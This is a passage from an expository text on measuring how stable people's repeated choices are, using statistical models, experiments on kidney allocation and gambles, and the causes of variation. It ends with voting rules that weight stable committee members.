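When we have few answers from one person, we can combine them with what we already believe about people in general. A beta prior is a convenient way to do this. It has two numbers, a and b, which act like a earlier choices of A and b earlier choices of B. The estimate of p becomes

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

Setting a = b = 1 treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand and lowers Clara's estimate from 0.80 to 9/12 = 0.75. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The prior has less effect when there are more answers, so if Clara had picked A 80 times in 100, the estimate would be 0.79.

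We need shrinkage if we want to use log-odds. Someone who picks A ten times out of ten has an estimated p of 1, so her log-odds are ln(1/0), which is infinite. If a rule weighted members by their log-odds, one perfectly consistent member would outweigh all the others together. Yet ten identical answers are weak evidence that she would never pick B, since the 95% interval for p starts at 0.72. Adding one imaginary answer for each site gives an estimate of 11/12 and log-odds of 2.40. Adding half an answer for each gives log-odds of 3.04, and adding a hundredth gives 6.91. The weight of the most consistent members would therefore depend largely on how many imaginary answers the analyst chose to add.

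We can choose the prior less arbitrarily by estimating it from the group's mean m and variance V. The two parameters of a beta prior add up to m(1−m)/V − 1, which is the number of answers the prior counts as. If m = 0.60 and V = 0.12, the members differ a great deal and the prior counts as only one answer, so Clara's estimate is 0.78. If V is instead 0.02, the members are more alike and the prior counts as eleven answers, so her estimate falls to 0.70.

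This method treats the majority and the minority differently. Suppose Dan, in the group with V = 0.02, picks B eight times in ten. His answers are as consistent as Clara's, but the group's leaning towards A raises his estimated p for A from 0.20 to 0.41. This makes his estimated response stability 59%, compared with 70% for Clara. The group prior may well best predict what each of them will choose next. For weighting votes, though, a symmetric prior with a = b avoids rating members as less stable because others disagree with them.

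### Separating slips from changes of preference

Unlike the methods described so far, the true-and-error model distinguishes a member who pressed the wrong button from one who preferred the other site that day, provided that people answer each question at least twice in a session and take part in several sessions. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, sets out the simplest version, in which a person's true preference stays the same within a session but may change between sessions. Each answer differs from the true preference with probability e, which is below one half, and errors are independent of each other. These errors are the kind of slips the tremble model describes.

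Let t be the share of sessions in which a person truly prefers A. Her two answers in a session then have the following probabilities:

- A both times: t(1−e)² + (1−t)e²
- B both times: te² + (1−t)(1−e)²
- one of each: 2e(1−e)

The last line does not contain t because, whichever site she prefers that day, exactly one of her answers is an error if they differ. We can therefore calculate e from the rate of reversals within sessions without knowing anything about her preferences. If she reverses herself in 20% of sessions, 2e(1−e) = 0.20 and e is about 0.11. She would have the same error rate if she answered at random about 23% of the time and correctly otherwise, since half of random answers are right.

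Once we have e, we can find t. If she picks A in 60% of all her answers, then t(1−e) + (1−t)e = 0.60, and t is 0.63. But other people could pick A 60% of the time for different reasons.

| Person | A twice | B twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A, e = 0.40 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Prefers A in 63% of sessions, e = 0.11 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Prefers A in 60% of sessions, e = 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

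All three have a response stability of 60% over many sessions. The first has one lasting preference but often answers against it, while the third always answers according to her preference, but that preference changes. Researchers who recorded only the overall share of answers for A could not tell them apart. The last row would also describe a group of people who each attended one session, if 60% of them always preferred A and the rest always preferred B. Birnbaum illustrates this with one set of invented data, which he interprets first as twenty sessions with one person and then as one session with each of twenty people.

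The simple model implies that switches from A to B within a session are as common as switches from B to A, and we can check this against the answers. If 25% of sessions went from A to B and only 5% from B to A, the model would be wrong, perhaps because the first answer or the questions in between had influenced the second answer.

The assumption of a single error rate may also be wrong. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) describes a more general model in which the rate can depend on the question and on what the person truly prefers. People are more likely to make an error when choosing between two complicated gambles than between $50 and $20, and someone in a mood to take risks may also be more careless. Asking one question twice doesn't provide enough information to estimate separate rates for people who prefer A and people who prefer B, but asking two questions twice each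 does, because the sixteen possible patterns of answers are enough to estimate the rates and still test the model.

The model needs a lot of data to estimate the error rate, e, precisely. If Clara reverses herself in two sessions out of ten, the 95% interval for her reversal rate runs from about 6% to 51%, so e could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.50. With 20 reversals in 100 pairs of answers, the range for e narrows to between 0.07 and 0.18. We could get 100 pairs by asking ten questions in each of ten sessions, if we assume that she is equally error-prone on all ten questions. *Individual true and error model: getting the most out of limited data* (2020) notes that such experiments often involve several sessions of an hour or more.

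Some evidence suggests that people's preferences change between sessions. Birnbaum reports that he and Bahra found people who reversed all twenty of their answers from one block of questions to another. If the answers were independent and each p constant, the chance of this in any given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca also report that people agree with their earlier answers more when less time has passed. Gradual change would explain this, and *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023) describes a version of the model in which true preferences drift.

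Measured stability therefore depends on when the questions are asked. The person with e = 0.11 and t = 0.63 gives the same answer 80% of the time within a session. If her preferences in two distant sessions are unrelated, she gives the same answer in both only 52% of the time. A committee would usually find her steady if it asked her ten times in one afternoon, but close to indifferent if it asked her once a month.

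### Designing the questions

Suppose a tired participant always clicks the left-hand option. If site A is always on the left, he will seem to have a perfectly stable preference for it. If A is on the left half the time, his response stability will be close to 50%, which better describes his view of the sites. In their repeated kidney questions, Boerstler and colleagues randomly switched the two patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the patients' features. They also included questions in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant, and discarded any session in which a participant gave that patient the kidney.

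Shuffling also makes it harder to recognise a question and repeat the earlier answer from memory. If a person with p = 0.60 remembers and repeats her first answer half the time, and otherwise decides afresh, her self-agreement rate rises from 0.52 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76. We would expect that rate from someone with p = 0.86 and no memory of her answers. Memory can also lower the rate, if people think that a repeated question is an invitation to reconsider.

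Filler questions help to prevent this. In the design Birnbaum describes, a session might contain 50 questions, with the two showings of the same question far apart, and another 50 or so unrelated questions before the next session. The kidney experiments repeated only six patient pairs among the 60 questions in each session. Longer gaps between sessions weaken memory further, but they also give people more time to change their minds. To measure slips, we should therefore repeat questions within a session with plenty of filler between them, but finding out whether a preference lasts requires sessions on different days.

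Even a good design won't make the answers fully independent. Wilcox (2024) notes in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* that economists and psychologists commonly assume independence when they fit models of choice. If the answers aren't independent, the intervals for p will usually be too narrow. The person with e = 0.11 and t = 0.63 gives two answers per session, and the correlation between them is about 0.58. Over ten sessions, her twenty answers provide only as much information about p as thirteen independent ones would, even if her preferences in different sessions are unrelated.

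Birnbaum tests for this problem by checking whether people reverse more of their answers between sessions that are further apart, and whether the number of reversals varies more between pairs of sessions than chance would allow. To find out what chance allows, he shuffles each person's answers to each question among the sessions thousands of times and recalculates the result. He concluded that a well-known dataset of choices between gambles failed these tests, but Cha and colleagues (2013), who included some of the researchers behind the dataset, disputed this.

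### When noise looks like a change of preference

If we treat a person's first answer as her preference, we will mistake random variation in her choices for changes of mind. If everyone chooses A with probability p = 0.60, about 40% of those who first picked A will pick B the next time, although nobody's p has changed.

Psychologists have long argued about a subtler version of this mistake. In 1956, Jack Brehm reported that people rate an option higher after choosing it and rate the rejected one lower. If choosing has this effect, asking someone to choose will make her later answers more stable, and we can't measure her stability without changing it. In the usual experiment, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. Researchers call it "spreading" when the chosen item moves up relative to the rejected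 one.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that noise can produce spreading by itself. They discuss a study in which children chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The researchers had expected 50% if choosing had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. But ratings are imprecise, so a child may have slightly preferred one sticker all along. Three stickers can be ranked in six ways, and in three of these the first choice ranks above the rejected sticker. The rejected sticker ranks above the third one in only one of those three. If preferences stay constant, children should therefore pick the rejected sticker about 33% of the time, not 50%.

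To test the argument, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking and half made it afterwards. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 places in the second. The choice can't have caused the change in the second group, because those students had not made it yet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 100 students, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so choosing may have had some effect.

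They also offered a proof that constant preferences and noisy ratings always produce spreading. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi gave a counterexample that satisfies all of the proof's assumptions, but in which the chosen item's rating can fall relative to the rejected item's. The claim does hold when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the traditional experiment is flawed, but think that decades of consistent results still point to a real effect. Sharot and colleagues (2010) avoided the flaw by fixing the choices in advance and misleading participants into thinking they had made them. Participants still came to prefer what they believed they had chosen. Asking people to choose therefore seems likely to change their preferences somewhat, though probably by less than the older experiments suggest.

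### Asking about many pairs

Repeating one question is a slow way to learn about a person, and she will notice if we do it too often. We can instead ask her about many different pairs and fit a logit model, which applies the logistic curve to the features of the options. For a choice between library sites, it might be

log-odds of A = w₁ × (difference in convenience) + w₂ × (difference in size)

where the differences are A's score minus B's. A computer finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the person's actual answers most probable. With these we can estimate p for any pair of sites that we can describe by the same features, including pairs she has never seen. Boerstler and colleagues fitted such a model to each participant in the kidney study, with features such as the years of life that each patient would gain.

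The ratio of the weights shows what a person cares about, and their magnitude shows how sensitive the person's choices are to it. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.6 for convenience and 0.8 for size, and Ben's are 3 and 4. They make the same trade-off between convenience and size. But if option A is one unit more convenient than option B and the same size, Ana picks A 65% of the time and Ben picks it 95% of the time. Ben's larger weights may mean stronger preferences or less noise, as with any choice probability.

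Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each participant's weights so that their squares added up to 1. This makes it easier to compare people's priorities, but it removes the information about sensitivity. For example, Ana's and Ben's weights would both become 0.6 and 0.8. Measuring stability with a logit model requires the original weights.

Small samples cause the same trouble here as with a single pair. If some set of weights correctly predicts all of a person's answers, making those weights larger always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit. Even when no set of weights does, the estimates still tend to be too large if there are few answers. A prior that pulls the weights towards zero or towards the group's average solves the first problem and reduces the second.

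A logit model can also treat an unusual rule as noise. Suppose Clara never accepts a site on a main road, but the model has no feature for roads. Some of her choices will contradict the fitted weights, and the model will estimate a low sensitivity for her even if she would answer every question the same way again. We can detect this by repeating some of the pairs. If the model gives her a p of 0.60 for a pair on which she picks the same site in all ten sessions, it probably leaves out something she cares about.

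## How stable are people's choices, and why do they vary?

When people face the same choice again, they almost always give the same answer if one option is plainly better, but many change their answer if each option has something in its favour. Researchers have found this in moral choices about other people and in choices between gambles for money. They disagree more about the causes, which matter if a group wants to use stability to decide how much each member's preference should count.

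### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler and colleagues recruited participants for the kidney study's two experiments, Study One and Study Two, through Prolific, an online service. The patients in Study One differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. Those in Study Two differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, how many hours they could work after the transplant, and obesity.

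In each study, the researchers expected people to agree about three of the six repeated pairs (the easy pairs below) and to disagree about the other three (the divisive pairs). Each repeated pair came up once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. In one divisive pair, the first patient would gain more years of life (25 versus 20), had more elderly dependents (two versus one), and was a normal weight rather than overweight like the second. But the second patient had waited longer (seven years versus five) and could work more hours a week (30 versus 10).

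| Pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, easy pairs | 99.0–99.5% | about 99% |
| Study One, divisive 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Study One, divisive 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, divisive 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Study Two, divisive 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, divisive 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
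| Study Two, divisive 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

If 99% of all answers favour one patient, hardly anyone can have varied their answers, so average stability on the easy pairs had to be close to 99%. The more evenly divided pairs are more informative. Where the answers split 63 to 37, average stability could have been anywhere from about 63% to 100%, and it was 86%. Study Two gives a better picture of how people answer difficult questions, because two of the pairs meant to be divisive in Study One were not very divisive.

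Stability varied widely between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. On each divisive pair, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer, while three or four had a response stability below 60%. These last counts come from a table that covers 55 people, although the analysis included 52. The averages and their spread imply that two answers by the same participant to the same divisive pair differed about one time in five.

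The samples were small, and many people dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, which was 19 of the 30 recruited for Study One and 52 of the 82 recruited for Study Two. In Study Two, only 29 people, about a third of the recruits, answered all 600. If people who lose interest also answer less carefully, leaving them out would make the group's choices look more stable than they were. Most participants were in the United States and had nothing at stake, so the choices of doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable.

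The researchers also used the questions they did not repeat. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients, and counted how often the models from two sessions agreed. In Study Two, models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. But the 60 answers from one session are too few to estimate a model exactly, so even when the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a real participant's models could therefore have arisen without any change in how that person decided.

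Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person from different sessions. Boerstler and colleagues found this small difference surprising. It probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers fitted each model to all of a person's sessions when comparing people, but to only one session when comparing sessions. The extra data reduced the error in the models of different people, which would probably have agreed less often if fitted to single sessions.

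People's answers to other moral questions are similarly unstable. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who asked people about dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice a few people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their answer on whether the person should make the sacrifice.

### Choosing between gambles

People also change their minds when their own money is at stake. Tversky (1969) showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many gave different answers to the same question. Camerer (1989), Starmer and Sugden (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) found such reversals in later experiments with gambles.

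Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between gambles with four equally likely payoffs, paid in tokens worth five cents each. In the first part, the students answered ten questions three times each, with the repetitions far apart and no warning that questions would come up again.

Six of the questions had a clearly better option. For example, one offered 85 tokens for certain against a gamble that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96. The other four were hard. In one of these, the first gamble paid 38 tokens three times in four and 77 otherwise, while the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. At most 6% of the students varied their choices on any question with a clearly better option, but 39% to 51% did on each hard question.

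When three answers to a question aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree. The chance that a student answered a hard question differently on two showings was therefore about 26–34%. This is higher than the rate for the divisive kidney pairs, but both sets of researchers chose questions they expected to be difficult, so we can't infer from either figure how often people would reverse an ordinary decision.

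Overall, 90% of the students varied at least once. Based on the results for single questions, we would expect 91% to vary on at least one of the four hard questions if varying on one had nothing to do with varying on another. The share of people who ever vary grows with the number of questions, so we should compare rates per question instead.

### Choosing an option or stating its value

People can also seem inconsistent when researchers measure their preferences through both choices and stated values. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 earlier experiments and found that in 67%, there was a statistically significant difference between the share of people who chose the safer option and the share whose valuations favoured it. But when they allowed one method to be noisier than the other, they could rule out constant preferences in only 20% of the experiments.

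The 20% figure depends on their strictest assumptions, which are that the noise is symmetric and unrelated to people's preferences, and that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. Both shares must then be above 50% or both below it, as with 70% and 55% but not 60% and 40%. In 45% of the experiments the shares were on opposite sides of 50%, but in many of these the difference could have been due to chance. The 20% fell to 9% when they allowed preferences to have any distribution, and to 3% when they also allowed the amount of noise to differ between people with different preferences.

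When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's answers, they usually rejected constant preferences. In about half of the 84 sets of linked data, people were more cautious when they stated a value than when they chose, so choosing doesn't always make people more cautious. It tended to do so when the alternative to a certain payment was a gamble with two outcomes, but tended to make them less cautious when the gamble had three.

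"Stable" in this research means that the same preference lies behind both kinds of answer. Someone whose preference is stable in this sense could still have a response stability of 55%, if her noise scale is large compared with her utility gap. The results therefore don't show that people answer consistently. They do suggest that a library committee could get different measures of stability depending on whether it asks members to choose between sites or to put a value on each.

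### Close calls

The most natural explanation for variation is that the options are close in value, so a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues used the logit model they had fitted to each participant to give each patient a priority score, which was the weighted sum of the patient's features. They measured how close each decision was by the difference between the two patients' scores.

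On the divisive pairs in Study Two, participants were more stable when this difference was larger. The Spearman correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, was 0.54. The association remained after the researchers accounted for some participants being more stable overall than others. However, they estimated the weights partly from answers to the same repeated pairs. If someone kept switching between two patients, the fitted weights would tend to give those patients similar scores, which could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

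Response times give similar evidence. On all three divisive pairs, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 seconds when they followed it. This fits the usual finding that people answer more slowly when two options are close in utility.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity in the kidney analysis by estimating each person's utility function from 20 pairs of gambles, then testing whether it predicted how consistently that person chose in 37 other pairs. People were less consistent when the estimated utility gap between the gambles was smaller, as the models with a constant noise scale imply.

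Agranov and Ortoleva argued that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation in their experiment. Once they knew whether a question was hard, the size of the difference added little to their predictions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard questions all had very small differences and the easy ones had large differences, with nothing in between, so the label "hard" already contained most of the information about the size of the difference. When they analysed only those seven questions in their own data, the effect of the difference disappeared in the same way, but it was clear in the full set of 37. This convincingly answers the statistical argument and makes closeness in expected utility the best-supported cause of variation in choices between gambles.

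Exact indifference is unlikely to explain why about half of the students varied their answers to a typical hard question, because exact ties should be rare. Only one of the students who explained their reasons to Agranov and Ortoleva mentioned indifference.

### Options that are hard to compare

A small utility gap doesn't always make people vary their choices. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered either 17 tokens for certain or an equal chance of 17 and 18. The average payoffs differed by half a token, or two and a half cents, but only 6% of the students varied their answers. In the hard question whose options had the same average payoff, 51% did. The first question is easy because one option is never worse than the other, as with the library site and the same site with a free bicycle rack.

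This suggests that people's choices may vary because they can't compare the options, even when those aren't close in value. Someone who cares about both convenience and size may have no settled way to trade one off against the other. Philosophers and economists would call her preferences incomplete, because she prefers neither site and doesn't consider them equally good.

A small improvement to one option should decide the choice for a person who is indifferent, but a person who can't compare the options may need a large one. In an experiment that fits the second pattern, described in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) offered people a choice between a certain payment and a gamble that paid $20 or nothing with equal probability, and let them leave the decision partly or wholly to chance. On average, people wanted to randomize for every certain payment between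 $5.30 and $12. They can't have been indifferent between the gamble and both of those sums. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), a later version of the work, reports that most people randomized in most of the questions.

The experiment doesn't prove that people were unable to compare the options, because they may have had complete preferences and liked a mixture of the two better than either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that incomplete preferences alone would not explain why people's choices vary more when the estimated utility gap is smaller. People would also have to find options harder to compare when they are closer in value.

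Having many details to compare doesn't seem to be enough to make people change their answers when a choice is repeated. In one easy kidney pair, the two patients differed in all five features, as did the patients in each divisive pair, but most of the differences favoured the same patient, and average response stability was 99%.

### Inattention

Some changes of answer are probably slips, but slips at a constant rate can't explain the results of the kidney studies. In the tremble model, the share of random answers is twice the gap between response stability and 100%. In Study Two, that share is between 1% and 2% on the easy pairs and 24–28% on the divisive pairs. For slips to explain this difference, people would have to lose concentration much more often on the questions that divide them.

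Boerstler and colleagues looked for other signs of carelessness. After each answer in Study Two, participants had to confirm which patient they wanted to give the kidney to, and could go back if they had clicked the wrong one. They went back in less than 2% of cases. The researchers also found no sign that participants were more stable when they spent longer on a question. If hasty clicking had caused most of the instability, we would expect unusual answers to be faster than usual ones, but they were slower.

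These checks don't rule out every lapse in attention. Someone can spend ten seconds on a question while thinking about something else, or confirm an answer without reading it. Boerstler and colleagues had already discarded sessions in which participants failed an attention check, and the people who stayed in the study were probably among the more conscientious. Inattention could matter more in a group that excluded no one.

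### Moods and learning

People may also change their answers because they evaluate the options differently on different days. If each way of evaluating them lasts for a while, answers given close together should agree more than answers given far apart. The changes over time that Keswani and colleagues found and the complete reversals that Birnbaum reported both fit this explanation. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 23% of the students changed their answers when the repetitions were far apart but never when the same question came up three times in a row. Their preferences may have changed between the distant repetitions, or they may have judged the options afresh at each distant repetition, with some error, and repeated their judgement when they knew that the question was the same.

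If people learn what they prefer as they answer, their choices should vary less later on. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 90% of the students varied in the first part, which had 40 questions, and 71% still varied when they met seven of the ten choices again. Some of them may have settled on an answer, although the change in how the questions were presented could also explain the fall. The students didn't find out how any gamble had turned out until the end, so they had little new information to learn from. A committee that visits the sites between votes might learn much more.

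### Varying on purpose

Some people seem to choose different options deliberately. In the later part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva told the students that each question would come up three times in a row. In at least one set of three, 71% of the students chose different gambles, and between 33% and 48% did so on each hard question. Their moods are unlikely to have changed within a few seconds, and students who had just worked out which gamble they preferred had no need to work it out again.

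The students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition. Two seconds is about as long as they needed to move the mouse and click, so they don't seem to have reconsidered the options each time. Afterwards, the researchers asked them why they had varied their answers. Two independent readers classified the explanations and agreed on those of 52 students who had varied. Of these, 41 said they had varied deliberately, 6 said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake. Many of the 41 wanted to spread their risk or try both options.

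Spreading risk made little sense here because the researchers paid each student for only one randomly selected round. Picking each gamble some of the time therefore amounted to tossing a coin between them. Someone who follows expected utility theory would have no reason to prefer the toss, because its value to her is the average of the two gambles' utilities, which can't be higher than the utility of the better one.

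Other theories allow a person to prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. In one that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss, a person values each gamble by several attitudes to risk and uses the lowest value. Suppose gamble A is worth $10 by her bolder attitude and $4 by her more cautious one, while gamble B is worth $4 by the bolder attitude and $10 by the more cautious one. She then values each gamble at $4. A coin toss between them may be worth a little under $7 by both attitudes, in which case she prefers the toss to either gamble.

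In one showing of each question in the first part, students could pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who is merely indifferent might let a coin decide for free but would have no reason to pay for it. In a separate experiment with stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students varied their answers when asked the same hard question three times in a row. Some students' choices therefore still varied at higher stakes, although 26 people are too few for a precise estimate.

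Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 overview also describes evidence from real decisions. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one of them, picked at random, would count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) found that 14% submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had nothing to gain strategically. In another experiment, people faced the same decision 20 times, and those who varied their answers in one kind of problem tended to do so in others.

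Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize, but doubt that this explains most variation in repeated choices. In their first experiment, people answered the same questions several times and could also ask to randomize. If people vary their answers to carry out a mixture they prefer, the proportions in their repeated choices should match the mixture they ask for. The researchers tested this prediction and rejected it. People were also more likely to ask to randomize when the options were closer in value. Closeness could therefore cause both behaviours, so people who vary more might also randomize more even if neither behaviour causes the other.

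Their other experiments suggest that few people want to randomize enough to pay for it. When a coin toss cost money, people chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did. People chose a free toss more often when all the payoffs were halved, which narrowed the gap between the gambles. But halving the payoffs also reduced how much money people gave up by leaving a decision to chance, so people who randomize deliberately could have responded the same way.

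The two sides are partly explaining different observations. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues account well for variation between distant repetitions, which most researchers use to measure stability. Their reanalysis doesn't explain why so many students varied their answers when they knew the same question would come up three times in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that fresh random influences on each answer could have caused this too, though the students' own explanations make deliberate variation more plausible. They also accept that changing preferences and mistakes contribute to variation in general. Some people probably randomize on purpose when a questionnaire's design encourages it, but most variation between widely spaced answers probably has other causes.

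### The same record from different causes

A committee member who picks site A 60 times in 100 could be close to indifferent, unable to compare the sites, careless, in different moods on different days, still learning about the sites, or varying her answers on purpose.

The order of her answers can also help explain why they varied. If she picked B mostly at the beginning, she may have learned something since, and if her choices of B were clustered on a few days, she was probably in a different state of mind then. To tell the other causes apart, the committee would have to change the question or the conditions.

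| Possible cause | What to try | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Near indifference | Improve one site slightly | She now picks the improved site almost every time |
| Inability to compare | Improve one site slightly | She varies about as much as before |
| Inattention | Add questions with an obvious answer | She sometimes gets them wrong |
| Passing states of mind | Ask twice in each of several sessions | Her answers agree within sessions but differ between them |
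| Learning | Give her more information and ask again later | She settles on one site |
| Deliberate randomization | Offer a coin toss for a small fee | She sometimes pays for it |

None of these tests is conclusive. A member with a large noise scale might keep varying her choice after a small improvement even though she can compare the sites. Someone might pay for a coin toss because she doesn't want to feel responsible for the decision. About one in ten of the students who deliberately randomized gave this reason. Several causes can also affect the same person. A member who finds two sites hard to compare may be swayed by her mood one day and toss a coin the next.

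## How would a group rule give more weight to stable members?

Rules that give more weight to stable members differ mainly in how quickly a member's influence grows as her choices become more consistent, so two rules can produce different group decisions from the same choice probabilities.

### Four rules

A majority of modal options gives each member one vote, however often she picks the other option, so it has no stability weight.

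A group can give more weight to stable members by averaging everyone's choice probabilities. *A Probabilistic Model of Social Choice* (Intriligator, 1973) proposes using this average as the group's own probability of choosing each option. To reach a definite decision, the group can choose A if the average is above one half. This is equivalent to adding up 2p − 1 for every member, where p is her probability of choosing A, and choosing A if the total is above zero. A member's 2p − 1 is positive if she leans towards A and negative if she leans towards B, and its size is her stability margin. All members are still equal in one sense, because each member of a committee of five contributes one fifth of the group's probability. But a member who wavers splits her fifth between the options, and the two parts largely cancel out.

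A third rule adds up the members' log-odds and chooses A if the total is positive. If p measured how often a member judged a question of fact correctly, and members made mistakes independently, log-odds would be the best possible weights.

Finally, a group can hold a majority vote with explicit weights, for example by multiplying each member's vote by her response stability. It can also set a minimum stability and count only the votes of members who reach it. With two options, averaging and adding log-odds are also weighted majority votes, but their formulas determine the weights.

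| Rule | Weight at 60% stability | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of modal options | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Adding log-odds | 0.41 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Majority weighted by response stability | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Majority with a minimum stability of 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Two committees

In the library committee, three members pick A 60% of the time and two pick B 95% of the time. A second committee has four members who pick A 70% of the time and one who picks B 99% of the time. Each cell below gives the winner and the total weight on each side.

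| Rule | Three at 0.60 for A, two at 0.95 for B | Four at 0.70 for A, one at 0.99 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of modal options | A, 3 to 2 | A, 4 to 1 |
| Averaging | B, 1.80 to 0.60 | A, 1.60 to 0.98 |
| Adding log-odds | B, 5.89 to 1.22 | B, 4.60 to 3.39 |
| Majority weighted by response stability | B, 1.90 to 1.80 | A, 2.80 to 0.99 |
| Majority with a minimum stability of 80% | B, 2 to 0 | B, 1 to 0 |

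In the first committee, every rule that uses stability overturns the majority, though weighting by response stability does so only narrowly. The average probability of choosing A is (3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.38. In the second committee, the average is (4 × 0.70 + 0.01)/5 = 0.56, so A wins under averaging but loses under log-odds.

The two rules disagree because averaging caps each member's pull at 1, while log-odds have no limit. Under averaging, even a member who always picks B can outweigh only two members who each pick A 70% of the time. Under log-odds, a member who picks B 99% of the time outweighs five such members, and one who picks it 99.9% of the time outweighs eight. Going from 98% to 99% adds only 0.02 to a member's pull under averaging but 0.70 to their log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

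This makes adding log-odds hard to apply fairly, because the result can depend on differences that nobody can measure with a reasonable number of questions. In the second committee, the steady member outvotes the other four if she picks B more than 96.7% of the time. Suppose she picks B in 49 of 50 answers. The chance of exactly this result is 31% if her true probability of picking B is 0.99 and 27% if it is 0.96, so the answers barely help decide which site should win.

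A minimum stability requirement creates a similar problem at the cut-off. If the committee requires 80% and asks each member ten times, a member whose true stability is exactly 80% will fail about one time in three, while a member at 70% will pass 38% of the time. Graded weights reduce the effect of such errors.

A cut-off and a weight can belong to the same family of rules. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, start from a consistency condition. However we divide a group in two, the result for the whole group must be a weighted average of the results for the two parts. If one half of a committee would choose A with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.7, the full committee's probability must lie between them. They prove that every such rule gives each member a fixed weight and a rank, and averages only over the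 highest-ranked members present. A minimum stability corresponds to two ranks, and members below the cut-off count only if nobody reaches it. The group can choose the weights, but they generally cannot depend on who else is present, as they would if the steadier half of the committee got a double vote. The theorem applies only if there are at least three options and enough variety among the members.

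### What happens in a single ballot

Most committees vote only once, so they never learn their members' choice probabilities. If each member of the library committee votes as her p describes and the votes are independent, A gets the three votes it needs only 26% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would therefore usually choose B, although a majority of modal options would always choose A. The two steady members nearly always vote for B, so B wins if even one of the other three joins them. In the second committee, A wins 65% of ordinary votes.

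An ordinary ballot already favors stable members, even if no one measures their stability. To remove this advantage, a group would have to ask each member several times and count only the option she chose most often.

Peter Fishburn published a comment on Intriligator's model in 1975 and then studied ballots of this kind, in which nobody can observe the voters' probabilities. In *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences*, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) considered rules that use the numbers of votes for two candidates to set each candidate's chance of winning. The rules had to treat voters alike and candidates alike, and an extra vote could never hurt a candidate. They showed that all such rules are mixtures of a few basic ones, ranging from always tossing a coin to simple majority. With five voters, one basic rule between these extremes elects a candidate who gets at least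 four votes and otherwise tosses a coin.

A group can also carry out Intriligator's averaging without estimating anyone's p, by drawing one member at random and following her answer. In the library committee, this selects A with probability 0.38, which is the average. The procedure belongs to Fishburn and Gehrlein's family. In a committee of five, it gives the same chances as using simple majority 20% of the time, requiring four votes 40% of the time and requiring all five 40% of the time, with a coin toss whenever neither option gets the required votes.

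### Three options

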